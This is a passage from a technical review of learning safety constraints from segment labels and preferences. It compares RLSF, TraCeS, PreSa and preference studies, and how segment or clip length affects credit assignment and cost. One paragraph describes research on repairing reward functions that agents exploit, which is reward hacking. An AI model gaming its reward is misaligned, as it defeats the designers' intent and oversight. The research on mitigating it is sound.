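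Redistribution also identifies steps that predict a violation, whether or not they cause it, as Gelo and colleagues acknowledge. If every recorded trip down the ramp ended in the cycle lane, the method assigns most of the cost to the ramp, even if a better policy could use it safely. A recorded trip that ended safely would correct this, but the method learns from a fixed set of trips and can't collect new ones.

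The recurrent network can use the earlier steps of a run as context, but the policy trains only on the current state, action, reward and redistributed cost. Unlike TraCeS, the method doesn't give the policy the network's summary of the past.

### Learn a policy without a cost for each step

A learner could also skip the cost function and train the policy directly on segment labels. Gong and colleagues do this with PreSa, which combines safety labels with preferences about how well the agent performs the task. It learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour without estimating a reward or cost for any step.

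PreSa starts with a reference policy, π_ref, that imitates all the recorded segments. It then gives each segment a score based on how much more likely the new policy is to take the recorded actions:

$$u=\beta\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{segment}}\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}-z,$$

where β is a constant and z is the average score over all segments. A sigmoid turns u into the probability that the segment is safe. The policy has to give the correct labels an average probability of at least δ, which Gong and colleagues set to 0.9 or 0.95 depending on the domain. Within that limit, it learns from the preferences. In effect, PreSa makes the actions in safe segments more likely and those in unsafe segments less likely.

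The credit assignment problem remains. The score is a sum, so the label on an unsafe segment lowers the log-probability of every action in it with equal weight. Safe segments have to make the harmless actions likely again, just as they have to correct the copied labels in RLSF.

PreSa is better suited to data in which most segments are unsafe, because it weights the two labels according to how common they are. RLSF's cut at one half has no such adjustment. With a cost limit of 20, between 74% and 78% of segments were unsafe in three of the four tasks for which Gong and colleagues report the balance. Across the four tasks and three cost limits, PreSa's average cost was 0.29 times the limit with the weights and 3.72 times the limit without them.

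In the main experiments, a script generated preferences and safety labels for 10,000 pairs of segments in each of 38 simulated tasks. PreSa's average cost was within the limit on 31 of the tasks. A version of Safe RLHF, which first learns a reward and a cost function and then trains a policy on them, was within the limit on about a dozen, but its average reward was higher than PreSa's in all three groups of tasks.

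A much simpler method also stayed within the limit on 31 tasks. It imitated only the recorded runs whose true total cost was within the limit, which requires one yes-or-no label per run and no credit assignment. It earned more reward than PreSa in two groups of tasks and less in the third. But it needs enough safe runs to imitate, and it can't learn from the safe parts of an unsafe run.

Gong and colleagues also collected human labels for two driving tasks, an intersection and a U-turn. Human evaluators judged 85% of PreSa's runs safe, compared with 63% for Safe RLHF and 77% for a policy trained on overall preferences that mixed performance and safety. Each figure comes from only ten runs per training seed, with three seeds per task.

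The theoretical guarantee is weaker than Gong and colleagues suggest. They prove that, as the data grow, a policy's average score for classifying labels on the recorded segments approaches its score on new segments from the same source. They conclude that a policy that appears safe on the data will probably remain safe in use. But a new policy can reach states that the old ones never visited, and the theorem doesn't cover those.

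Segment length had little effect on average in Gong and colleagues' tests on eight tasks. The average cost was 1.06 times the limit with 32-step segments, 0.81 with 64 steps and 0.90 with 128 steps, though the 128-step average leaves out one task whose runs were too short. On the other seven tasks, the averages were 1.05, 0.91 and 0.90. The effect differed between tasks. For a drone flying in a circle, cost fell from 0.99 to 0.32 as segments got longer, while for a four-legged robot running along a track it was 0.79 at 32 steps and 1.26 at 128.

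The labelling rule probably explains part of this stability, because Gong and colleagues permit more cost in longer segments, while the any-unsafe-step rule does not.

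## What happened when researchers varied the length of safety labels?

Researchers have rarely changed the length of a safety label while keeping everything else the same. Chirra and colleagues trained RLSF on labels for whole runs in some tasks and for single steps in others. They compared lengths directly in two tasks. Low and colleagues varied the checkpoint interval of TraCeS. In both studies, a script with access to the true cost supplied all or nearly all of the labels.

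### Whole runs in some tasks, single steps in others

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on simulated robots with several kinds of safety rule. In the position tasks, the robot has to stay in a permitted area. Point Circle and Car Circle, for example, reward a robot for circling a central point but count every step outside two boundary lines as unsafe. In the speed tasks, three running robots called HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d must not exceed half the top speed of a version trained on reward alone. Both kinds of task allow no unsafe steps, and each label covered a whole run of 500 or 1,000 steps.

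In the obstacle tasks, Goal and Push, the robot has to reach a place, or push a block there, without touching fixed or moving obstacles. The tasks allow 35 or 40 unsafe steps in a run of 1,000. Chirra and colleagues used single-step labels because the robot touches the obstacles only briefly. They also used them in three driving scenarios of 100 steps each, where untrained policies were too unsafe for longer segments.

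| Task | Safety rule | Steps per label | Unsafe steps allowed per run | Violation rate | Reward relative to known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | Position | 500 | 0 | 1.9% | 80% |
| Car Circle | Position | 500 | 0 | 0.54% | 65% |
| HalfCheetah | Speed | 1,000 | 0 | 0.06% | 76% |
| Hopper | Speed | 1,000 | 0 | 0.29% | 83% |
| Walker2d | Speed | 1,000 | 0 | 0.05% | 94% |
| Point Goal | Obstacles | 1 | 40 | 3.5% | 94% |
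| Car Goal | Obstacles | 1 | 40 | 4.1% | 89% |
| Point Push | Obstacles | 1 | 35 | 3.1% | 45% |
| Car Push | Obstacles | 1 | 35 | 2.8% | 50% |

RLSF's figures are averages over six training runs. The last column divides RLSF's average reward by the reward of the best single run of PPO-Lagrangian, a standard constrained algorithm with access to the true cost. Comparing an average with a best run makes RLSF look somewhat worse than it was.

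Labels on whole runs were enough for RLSF to keep violations below 2% in the five position and speed tasks shown. But the result also depended on the method. On Point Circle, two methods that imitate good runs and steer away from bad ones had violation rates of 11% and 35%, even though they received a label for every run and RLSF received labels for only some.

Whole-run labels are useful only if some runs are entirely safe, and a limit of zero pushes training toward such runs. At a violation rate of 0.05%, Walker2d averages 0.5 unsafe steps per run, so at least half of its runs have none. A trained Point Goal policy averages 35 unsafe steps per run, so even a good run would nearly always be labelled "unsafe".

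The clustering of unsafe steps must have helped as well. A violation rate of 1.9% on Point Circle means an average of about 9.5 unsafe steps per 500-step run. If those steps were independent, only about one run in 15,000 would be entirely safe, and RLSF would have learned that everything was unsafe. Probably the robot stays outside the boundary for many steps in some runs and never crosses it in others.

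The tasks in the table also differ in their hazards and in how many violations they tolerate, so the table doesn't show the effect of label length. Low reward isn't a reliable sign that long labels have spread blame over safe states, either. RLSF earned only about half of the comparison reward in the two Push tasks, where the labels covered single steps and so couldn't have spread blame.

### The direct comparison in RLSF

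Chirra and colleagues also varied the segment length in Point Goal and Point Circle, which use the same simple robot. They found that RLSF overestimated the cost much more in Point Goal and its performance dropped significantly as a result. This fits the theory, since brief contacts scattered through a run put far more safe states into segments labelled unsafe than one long stay outside a boundary does.

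RLSF could use segments of up to 20 steps in Point Goal once the policy is trained, according to the earlier formula, if the contacts are independent. The main experiments did not test any length between 1 and 500 steps.

Plots of the learned cost against the true cost show the same difference on a smaller scale. With single-step labels in Point Goal, the learned cost closely matched the true cost once RLSF had enough data. With whole-run labels in Point Circle, the learned cost was slightly too high. The overestimate was larger in Car Circle, where Chirra and colleagues tried to recover some of the lost reward by raising the cost limit.

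In another experiment, Chirra and colleagues froze the cost functions learned on Point Circle and Point Goal and used them to train a different robot, the four-legged Doggo, from scratch. They compared the results with those from training on the true cost.

On the Circle task, where the cost function came from whole-run labels, Doggo had a violation rate of 0.18% and a reward of 2.00 with the learned cost, compared with 0.63% and 2.69 with the true cost. One would expect this kind of caution from a cost function that is too high. On the Goal task, where the cost function came from single-step labels, the differences in cost and reward were within the margin of error. However, each result is an average over only three training runs, and the two tasks differ in more than label length.

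### Why an overestimate can persist

If RLSF overestimates how unsafe a safe region is, the policy avoids that region and the evaluator can't correct the error. Outdated labels from early, unsafe policies could also keep that estimate too high. But when RLSF kept only its latest 100,000 labelled steps, the policy became more cautious.

This result is consistent with the idea that the learned cost stays too high in some regions because the robot avoids them. It doesn't prove this, since a small buffer also leaves the network with less data overall. A more direct test would send the robot into those regions, collect labels there, and check whether the learned cost falls.

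### Checkpoints every 20, 40 and 100 steps

Low and colleagues came closer to varying length alone. They gave TraCeS 1,000 labelled runs on each of four tasks that limit a robot's speed. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, and they used checkpoint intervals of 20, 40 and 100 steps. The script labelled a run unsafe from the point where its total cost passed 25.

The table gives averages over eight training runs, with standard deviations in brackets. A policy is within the limit if its cost is at most 25.

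| Task | Measure | 20 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Reward | 2,522 (150) | 2,767 (124) | 2,803 (99) |
| | Cost | 16.3 (4.7) | 14.3 (3.6) | 14.0 (3.0) |
| HalfCheetah | Reward | 2,086 (423) | 2,131 (280) | 1,991 (257) |
| | Cost | 21.3 (2.6) | 28.3 (8.6) | 22.6 (7.8) |
| Hopper | Reward | 1,426 (123) | 1,505 (161) | 1,502 (125) |
| | Cost | 18.0 (4.7) | 24.5 (13.3) | 26.3 (20.2) |
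| Walker2d | Reward | 1,657 (277) | 1,398 (139) | 1,380 (321) |
| | Cost | 22.6 (8.1) | 29.6 (12.5) | 28.0 (10.5) |

As expected, Walker2d does worse with sparser labels, losing about a sixth of its reward while its average cost rises above the limit. Low and colleagues suggest that a fast Walker2d operates close to the safety limit, so small errors in locating violations have large effects. Hopper's cost also rises. HalfCheetah's cost rises at 40 steps and falls back at 100, while Ant earns more reward at a slightly lower cost.

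Few of these differences are clearly more than chance. In a t-test on the published averages and standard deviations, Ant's reward rises significantly from 20 to 100 steps (p ≈ 0.001), while Walker2d's fall from 20 to 40 steps is borderline (p ≈ 0.04). The exact p-value for Walker2d is uncertain because Low and colleagues give the standard deviation at 20 steps as 277 in one place and 227 in others. With sixteen possible comparisons against the 20-step results, one borderline difference would be unsurprising.

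Cost doesn't change significantly on any single task, and the averages above 25 are too uncertain to show that the policies exceed the limit. Across the four tasks, the average cost is 19.6 at 20 steps, 24.2 at 40 and 22.7 at 100. The rise from 20 to 40 steps is a little over twice its standard error, which is modest evidence that sparser labels make the policies less safe, but the cost doesn't rise further at 100 steps.

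For Hopper, segment length affects the spread between training runs more than the average cost. The standard deviation of the cost rises from 4.7 at 20 steps to 20.2 at 100. Seven training runs with a cost of 19 and one with a cost of 77 would almost exactly match the table's average and spread at 100 steps. If something like this happened, sparser labels left most policies about as safe as before but occasionally led to a very unsafe one. A designer who can train only one policy would care more about that risk than the average.

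Ant's improvement must come from how TraCeS uses the labels, not from better information. Every checkpoint in the 40-step and 100-step settings is also a checkpoint in the 20-step setting, so the 20-step labels on a run include all the sparser ones. Another of Low and colleagues' experiments supports this. Lowering the floor on each step's log probability from −7 to −10 made more difference than a fivefold change in the interval, raising Ant's reward from 2,522 to 2,918 while its cost stayed at 16.3.

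Lengthening the interval also reduces the number of labels as well as the precision with which they locate violations. A run of 1,000 steps has 50 labels at the shortest interval and 10 at the longest, so any loss could come from either change. A better comparison would add runs at the longer intervals to keep the total number of labels the same.

The later labels may also have mattered less because Low and colleagues had already trained TraCeS's estimator on a separate set of recorded runs before training the policy. After this first stage, the estimator predicted 89% to 97% of unseen labels correctly. Without it, TraCeS still stayed within the limit on all four tasks they tried, but they didn't repeat the test with longer intervals.

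### One label at the end of each run

Low and colleagues also removed the checkpoints and gave TraCeS one label at the end of each of 5,000 runs. The table compares these results with their main experiments, which had checkpoints every 20 steps for Ant and HalfCheetah and every 5 steps for AntRun and CarRun. In AntRun and CarRun, a robot runs along an avenue between safety boundaries.

| Task | Steps per run | Reward with checkpoints | Reward with final label only | Cost with checkpoints | Cost with final label only |
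|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,000 | 2,885 | 2,519 | 19.5 | 16.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | 2,373 | 1,530 | 22.4 | 50.8 |
| AntRun | 200 | 591 | 518 | 21.4 | 26.6 |
| CarRun | 200 | 568 | 511 | 23.3 | 6.2 |

Reward fell by 10% to 13% on three tasks and by 36% on the fourth, HalfCheetah. HalfCheetah had only about 2,700 labelled runs in the main experiment, so the number of labelled runs doesn't explain its larger loss. On Ant, 5,000 runs with one label each gave almost the same result as 1,000 runs with fifty labels each.

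The effect on safety differed by task. The CarRun policy became much more cautious, while the HalfCheetah policy's average cost rose to twice the limit. The standard deviation of HalfCheetah's cost was 51.6, so some training runs must have been far worse than others. When RLSF's labels are correct, its errors are all false alarms, but TraCeS can also assign too little cost to the steps that caused a violation, which makes an unsafe policy look acceptable.

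RLSF's reward on HalfCheetah was also higher in the study with shorter labels, but the improvement may have little to do with label length. The reward was 2,113 with the whole-run labels of Chirra and colleagues, and 2,469 in Low and colleagues' comparison, which had a label every 20 steps. The second study also raised the cost limit from 0 to 25 and trained RLSF's cost function on recorded data beforehand. PPO-Lagrangian, which was given the true cost, also got a higher reward in the second study, with an average of 3,008 compared with 2,787 for its best run in the first.

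### Segment length in recorded data

Gong and colleagues trained PreSa on recorded segments of 32, 64 and 128 steps and found little change in average cost. The differences between tasks were much larger. At every length, the cost was nearly four times the limit for a four-legged robot moving in a circle and zero for a car driving along a track. The largest change between lengths was for a rolling ball, whose cost fell from 1.12 times the limit at 32 steps to 0.09 times at 64.

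PreSa received 10,000 pairs of segments at each length, so it had four times as much behaviour to learn from at 128 steps as at 32. The extra data probably made little difference, since increasing the number of pairs from 2,000 to 10,000 at the standard length reduced the average cost only from 0.84 to 0.81 times the limit. A more serious problem is that the segments used for PreSa's preferences changed length along with those used for its safety labels, so either change could have affected the policy.

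Two papers on imitating recorded behaviour also tested "trajectory length", but they varied the length of the pieces the learner processes, not the length of the segment each label covers. *OSIL* (2026) compared pieces of 2 to 30 steps on the harder version of Point Circle and found that shorter pieces worked about as well as longer ones and took less computing time. *SafeMIL* compared pieces of 1, 5 and 10 steps on Point Goal and found similar safety at each length, with a slight advantage for longer pieces. These results can help someone design a learner, but they don't show how long a labelled segment should be.

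### Why scripted labels can't show the value of context

A script that reads the true cost needs no context, so shortening a segment never hid a hazard from the labeller in these experiments.

Under the any-unsafe-step rule, correct labels on single steps also determine the label of every longer segment. Using longer segments can reduce the number of labels needed, or happen to suit a particular learner, but their labels add no information. These experiments therefore measure the drawbacks of longer segments but not the benefit of seeing context.

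The delivery robot's restart after an emergency stop shows how large the omission could be. Suppose a simulator records the stop and assigns a cost to the restart. A script could then label the restart correctly from one step because it reads the cost directly, but a person who saw only that step would probably label it "safe". An experiment with the script would favour single-step labels because it would not measure this human error.

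Low and colleagues added random errors to scripted labels, but random errors don't reproduce the consistent mistakes people make when a clip is too short. In a talk on RLSF, Chirra and colleagues list experiments with human subjects as future work, because they expect real feedback to be noisier than their synthetic labels.

Low and colleagues ran a small human study in which a person watched 150-step HalfCheetah runs and labelled each one unsafe if the robot fell. The researchers switched off the ordinary reward, so the policy learned only from these labels. They trained each method three times, with 100 labelled runs each time. The person then judged ten new runs from each trained policy without knowing which method had produced them. The robot stayed upright in 67% of the runs with TraCeS, 50% with RLSF, and 33% with a simpler method that estimates a cost and a limit separately.

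TraCeS succeeded in 20 of 30 test runs and RLSF in 15 of 30, a difference that could easily be chance. The study shows that TraCeS can learn something from a person's labels, but every labelled segment was 150 steps long, so the study didn't test the effect of length. A fall is also easy to recognise without much context. Gong and colleagues' driving study, which also used human labels, didn't vary segment length either.

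An experiment to measure the value of context would need hazards that people can't recognise from one step. Several groups could label the same recorded runs in segments of, for example, 1, 20 and 100 steps. At each length, some people would see only the segment and others would watch the whole run first. Comparing their labels with the true cost would show how many hazards people miss when they see less of the run. Training a policy on each set of labels would show whether those missed hazards do more harm than the false alarms from longer segments.

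## What happened when researchers varied the length of compared clips?

Researchers have tested more clip lengths for preferences between clips than for safety labels. Most of these tests concern reward, such as how fast a robot runs, and a script gives nearly all the answers. The tests are still relevant to safety labels, because both kinds of feedback require the learner to divide one judgement among many steps.

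### Longer clips, per comparison and per frame

The earliest evidence comes from Christiano and colleagues in 2017. Clips in their robot tasks lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the task. In one test, they cut the clips to a single step. A script supplied 700 comparisons and always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Performance differed greatly between single steps and longer clips, and the researchers concluded that single steps would need significantly more comparisons to give the same results.

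The script had access to the true reward, so a lack of context can't have made its single-step labels wrong. The single-step comparisons just covered less behaviour. With single steps, 700 comparisons cover 1,400 steps, while with the longer clips they cover 21,000 to 84,000.

Christiano and colleagues found that when people did the rating, longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. A 25-step clip, the length they used for Atari games, would then be more helpful than a single frame, but less than 25 times as helpful. They give no figures for this finding.

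People also found longer Atari clips easier to compare because they showed more context. In Q\*bert, where the player changes the colour of blocks by hopping on them, the agent trained on human comparisons never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest this may be because short clips of the game can be confusing. When points are rare, short clips produce more ties because the player often scores in neither clip.

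Raters were told to judge only what happened in the clip and to ignore how the agent got there. A clip that showed the agent dying was "definitely bad", but a clip that began just after its death counted as average play. This makes sense if the learner will add up the rewards inside each clip. In safety feedback, a rater following the same instructions would ignore a crash that is about to happen, or an emergency stop before the clip began.

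### Two models of how people choose

How much a longer clip helps depends on what raters base their choice on. The usual Bradley–Terry model is a summed-reward model, since it favours the clip with the higher total reward. The regret model of Knox and colleagues has the same form but favours the clip with the lower regret, or shortfall from the best possible behaviour. If G is a clip's regret, the probability of choosing clip 1 is

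$$ P_{\text{regret}}(1\succ 2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(G_2-G_1)}}.$$

The earlier formula for regret, with the car and the brick wall, applied only to environments without randomness. The general version adds up a shortfall for each step:

$$G=\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{clip}}\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

V\*(s) is again the expected total reward from state s under the best policy. Q\*(s,a) is the expected total if the agent first takes action a and then follows the best policy. The difference, V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a), is how much reward the agent loses on average by taking action a, and it is zero for the best action.

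Suppose the delivery robot gets a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the door. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the door and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split of choices. Each step away adds two steps to the robot's trip, one to go the wrong way and one to come back, so the second clip has a regret of 4 and the first has none. The regret model predicts that 98% of choices will favour the first clip.

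The models also score lucky outcomes differently. If the robot crosses on a red light and nothing hits it, the clip may have a good total reward but will still have high regret, because crossing on red is a bad choice on average.

According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), the preference models agree when both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task, and the environment has no randomness. As clips get shorter, more of the consequences fall outside them, and it matters more which model is right.

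### When length helped under each model

Knox and colleagues tested segments of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 and 20 steps in randomly generated grid worlds. Each segment started in a random state and continued with random actions. A script compared pairs of segments using one of the two models, and a learning algorithm based on the same model then fitted a reward function to the script's choices. The script either always chose the better segment or sampled its choice from the model's probabilities. The researchers used between 3 and 3,000 comparisons and measured how often the learned reward led to a near-optimal policy.

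For each number of comparisons, they calculated Kendall's τ between segment length and success. This correlation between two rankings equals 1 if longer segments always did better and is around 0 if length made no difference.

| Model | Script's answers | Average τ | p-value | Size of the effect, as Knox and colleagues judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | Always the better segment | 0.80 | 0.016 | Large |
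| Summed reward | Random, by the model | 0.51 | 0.016 | Smaller but visible |
| Regret | Always the better segment | 0.25 | 0.219 | None |
| Regret | Random, by the model | 0.47 | 0.016 | Minor |

The three equal p-values are weak evidence about the size of the effect. Each test used seven correlations, one for each number of comparisons, and 0.016 is the smallest p-value that a two-sided test of this kind can give with seven. Most likely, all seven correlations were positive in each test.

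Length probably helped more under summed reward because a short clip often leaves out the outcome. In the example with the door, the robot's steps towards the door and away from it look equally good until a clip is long enough to show the robot reaching it. Under regret, one step is enough to tell them apart, because the script already has information about where each step leads, which a person would have to work out.

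Knox and colleagues also prove that, under the summed-reward model, even unlimited one-step comparisons may not be enough to find a reward function with the right optimal policies. One-step comparisons involve no trade-off between immediate and later rewards, so they provide no information about how heavily to discount the future.

Every length had the same number of comparisons, so 20-step segments covered twenty times as much behaviour as single steps. Knox and colleagues suspect that longer segments give information that is harder to use but covers more transitions. Their human study used only three-step segments, so these results don't show how length affects human judgement.

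### One, 35 and 50 steps with 300 queries

A more recent test also kept the number of comparisons fixed. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to satisfy several "teachers" who want different things. The researchers tested clip length on a simulated running robot with two scripted teachers, one that preferred fast running and one that preferred slow, energy-efficient movement. Each teacher answered 300 queries about pairs of clips of 1, 35 or 50 steps, and the researchers repeated each setting five times.

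With shorter clips, the robot learned faster at first but stopped improving after about 200,000 training steps. With 50-step clips, it learned more slowly at first, then did better than it had with the shorter clips and kept improving.

Adikari and colleagues suggest that longer clips may give the reward model more context, but that seems unlikely to be the main reason. The scripted teachers needed no context, and the reward model can't use the surrounding steps because it scores each step from that step's state and action alone. The longer clips also covered far more behaviour. With 300 queries of two clips each, a teacher compares 30,000 steps in total if clips have 50 steps, but only 600 if they have one.

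In another experiment, Adikari and colleagues kept clip length fixed and changed how they chose the clips. Picking the pairs for which the reward model's predictions were least certain worked only modestly better than picking at random. They conclude that the amount of behaviour in each query matters much more than which clips it contains.

The length test used far fewer queries than the main experiments, which had 3,900 per teacher. With that many queries, even single-step clips would cover 7,800 steps of behaviour, and the gap between lengths might be smaller. Two members of the research team also acted as human teachers, but they compared only 50-step clips.

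### The same viewing time, divided differently

If raters can watch only a limited number of steps, longer clips mean fewer comparisons. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) analyse this case in *SP3O*. Their algorithm trains a policy directly on comparisons of clips, without first learning a reward function.

Their model of the rater lies between summed reward and regret. The rater adds up the discounted rewards in the clip and estimates how well the current policy will do from the clip's last step onwards. A rater can therefore prefer a robot that is approaching its goal to one that is moving away, without knowing the best possible behaviour. But the estimate may be wrong by up to ν.

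Suppose the rater views B steps in total. Each comparison takes 2k steps, so there are B/(2k) comparisons. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, the value of a clip, including what follows, lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent samples, then gives an error of at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\cdot B/(2k)}}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{k\ln(2/\delta)}{B}}$$

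with probability at least 1 − δ. This part grows with the square root of clip length, because longer clips leave fewer comparisons to average over.

The rater's own error comes on top. Its effect is at most ν, but it concerns rewards that come after the clip, so discounting shrinks it by a factor of γ for each additional step in the clip. The total error is therefore at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{k\ln(2/\delta)}{B}}+\gamma^{k-1}\nu .$$

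The figures below are illustrative calculations from this bound, with γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05, B = 90,000 and ν = 20. Clip values can be as high as 100, so the rater's estimate may be wrong by a fifth of the range.

| Clip length k | Error from having few comparisons | Error from the rater's estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 20.0 | 20.6 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 16.5 | 19.4 |
| 50 | 4.5 | 12.2 | 16.7 |
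| 200 | 9.1 | 2.7 | 11.8 |
| 500 | 14.3 | 0.1 | 14.4 |
| 1,000 | 20.2 | 0.0 | 20.2 |

The bound is lowest for clips of about 220 steps. With a larger viewing budget, the first kind of error shrinks, so the best length increases. With a sixteenth of the budget, single steps have the lowest bound, because there are too few long clips to average over.

Assmus and colleagues tested clips of 5 to 40 steps on a simulated running robot, using runs of 1,000 steps and six viewing budgets. They repeated the experiment with 4,000 random seeds. As predicted, the best clip length rose with the viewing budget.

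The bound explains the direction of this result better than the lengths themselves. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\sqrt{k}\,\gamma^{k-1}=\frac{1}{2\nu(1-\gamma)\ln(1/\gamma)}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{B}},$$

and a solution is a minimum only if k is greater than 1/(2 ln(1/γ)). With the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, that is about 50 steps. Among lengths from 5 to 40, the bound can therefore only favour one of the two extremes. It can't produce a best length that moves gradually through the range.

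The algorithm may give long clips another disadvantage. It weights each clip by how much more likely the new policy is to take the recorded actions, which it calculates by multiplying together one ratio per step. Even if every ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2, the product over 40 steps can be anywhere from about 0.0001 to 1,500. Longer clips can therefore make training less stable, whatever the rater does.

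The scripted rater also differed from the one in the theory. It estimated what would follow a clip by looking up what actually happened next in the same run. Its errors came from chance differences between runs, whereas a person might make the same mistake every time. It also answered each question 50 times so that the algorithm could estimate the probability of each choice. With 20-step clips and the standard budget of 90,000 steps, this comes to 112,500 answers for each of 100 policy updates, far more than people could give.

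Assmus and colleagues also compared segments with whole runs on three simulated robots. With the longest runs, at least one of the segment lengths they tried (5, 20 or 50 steps) beat all three methods that compare whole runs. But those methods also differ from the segment-based one in other ways, so segment length may explain only part of the advantage.

In another experiment, closer to safety, they trained a language model to write less toxic text. A program that scores toxicity chose between two pieces of writing. One version of the training compared single sentences, and the others compared whole continuations of a prompt. At each continuation length, every version compared about the same amount of text. When the continuations grew from 64 to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), toxicity fell faster with sentence comparisons and more slowly with whole-continuation comparisons.

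Feedback on individual sentences led to faster learning, but the final balance between low toxicity and staying close to the original model was similar. The program scored each sentence on its own, so it couldn't penalize one that is harmless by itself but offensive as a reply to the sentence before.

### Why choose whole runs?

Some researchers compare complete runs even though this makes credit assignment harder. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses preferences to learn a correction to a human-written reward function that an agent can exploit. Each comparison covers two whole runs, which last from 100 steps in a grid world to 5,760 steps in a simulation of insulin treatment.

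They chose whole runs because a script supplied the preferences. People's choices between short segments fit regret better than summed reward, so a realistic script for comparing segments should use regret. But calculating regret requires knowing the best possible behaviour from each state, which is extremely difficult in their tasks. Comparing whole runs avoids this problem because the runs begin and end in the same state, so the script can compare total rewards without leaving out what happens later.

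Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the harder credit assignment caused some of the noise in their results. They did not test shorter segments, so the size of this effect is unknown. Their reason for not using shorter segments applies mainly to simulated preferences. A person comparing short clips doesn't need to calculate regret, although the learning algorithm still relies on an assumed model of how the person chose.

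*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) shows that credit assignment is hard here because many combinations of step scores fit the same judgement, as with the prefix labels of TraCeS. The learner can rank segments correctly with any of these combinations, but a policy trained on the step scores would learn different behaviour from each.

They instead train the policy on the segment's total, so every action in a segment gets the same weight. On simulated robot tasks, this worked better than existing methods. For safety, it has the same drawback as RLSF's copied labels, since a harmless action gets the same weight as a violation in the same segment.

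### Fixed queries or fixed viewing

The results seem to disagree about whether longer clips are better, but the studies kept different things fixed.

| Study | Clip lengths | Held fixed | Steps viewed with the longest clips, relative to the shortest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 1 and 15–60 | Number of comparisons | 15 to 60 times | Longer clips much better |
| Knox and colleagues | 1 to 20 | Number of comparisons | 20 times | Longer clips better in three of four conditions |
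| Adikari and colleagues | 1, 35 and 50 | Number of comparisons | 50 times | 50 steps best by the end |
| Assmus and colleagues | 5 to 40 | Steps viewed | The same | Best length rises with the budget |

When the number of comparisons is fixed, longer clips add behaviour with no apparent drawback, so they are the better choice unless credit assignment becomes so difficult that the learner can't use the additional steps. When the total number of steps is fixed, longer clips leave fewer comparisons, so the learner has to get more from each one. Du and colleagues also kept the total behaviour fixed, by cutting the same episodes into more or fewer segments. They found that shorter segments sped up learning from yes-or-no feedback.

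Christiano and colleagues observed that longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame, which fits both kinds of study. However, Assmus and colleagues found that with a large enough viewing budget, longer clips worked better even when every length showed the same total number of steps.

Assumptions about noise can also change the result. If one robot earns 0.1 more reward per step than another, then under the summed-reward model a rater chooses the better robot 52% of the time from one-step clips and 99% of the time from fifty-step clips. Longer clips therefore make raters' answers more reliable, as well as showing more behaviour.

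Some studies leave out this advantage. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes a learner that effectively divides the total by the number of steps, so a longer clip doesn't automatically make the predicted choice more certain. Assmus and colleagues likewise scaled the scripted answers for whole runs so that the same difference in average reward gave the same probability at every run length. None of these studies measured how reliable people's choices were at each clip length, so it is still unclear which assumption better matches human raters.

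### From preferences to safety labels

The difference between fixing the number of queries and fixing viewing time also applies to safety labels. A label on the delivery robot's run had the highest entropy when the segment was 69 steps long, but single-step segments gave the most information per step watched. A test that fixes the number of labels will therefore favour longer segments more than one that fixes viewing time.

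The advantage of very long clips carries over less well to labelled segments. Under the any-unsafe-step rule, two segments that both contain a violation get the same label, even if one contains ten times as many. A comparison can still distinguish them. The illustrative calculation below uses pairs of segments from the delivery robot's runs, assuming that 1% of steps are unsafe and violations are independent.

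| Segment length k | Pairs with different safety labels | Pairs with different numbers of violations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 50 | 48% | 53% |
| 100 | 46% | 69% |
| 500 | 1.3% | 87% |

At 500 steps, safety labels almost never distinguish two segments, but a rater who counted violations perfectly could rank 87% of the pairs. Comparing 50-step segments or even whole runs can therefore be useful where nearly all segments of that length would be labelled "unsafe". People won't count perfectly, and it would be hard to tell four brief violations from five in a long video, although differences in severity can also help them choose.

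Single-step comparisons may be even less useful for safety than they were in the robot experiments. Running speed varies at every step, so two single steps usually differ in reward, but when violations are rare, 98% of such pairs are ties. A single-step safety label is just as predictable, but unlike a tie, it confirms that the step is safe.

Assmus and colleagues' argument for longer clips applies only partly to safety feedback. In their model, a rater's mistakes about the future matter less as clips get longer because later rewards are discounted. A limit on the total number of violations usually gives a late collision the same weight as an early one. Without discounting, a longer clip helps only if it shows more of what happens or helps the rater predict the rest. Their model also leaves out mistakes about the past. A rater who sees the delivery robot set off normally, but doesn't know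 that someone pressed the emergency stop forty steps earlier, can predict the rest of the run perfectly and still miss the violation.

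## How does the cost of labelling change with length?

Researchers who fix the number of labels in effect assume that labelling a one-step segment takes as long as labelling a thousand-step one. Those who fix viewing time assume that the judgement takes no time beyond the viewing. Christiano and colleagues found that neither assumption held for their raters. Short clips took some time just to understand, but for longer clips the time grew roughly in line with clip length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which time grew this way.

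Christiano and colleagues' raters took 3 to 5 seconds on average to compare two clips of 1 to 2 seconds each. If the clips played side by side, watching them once took 1 to 2 seconds, which left 1 to 4 seconds to understand them and choose. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole runs. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long.

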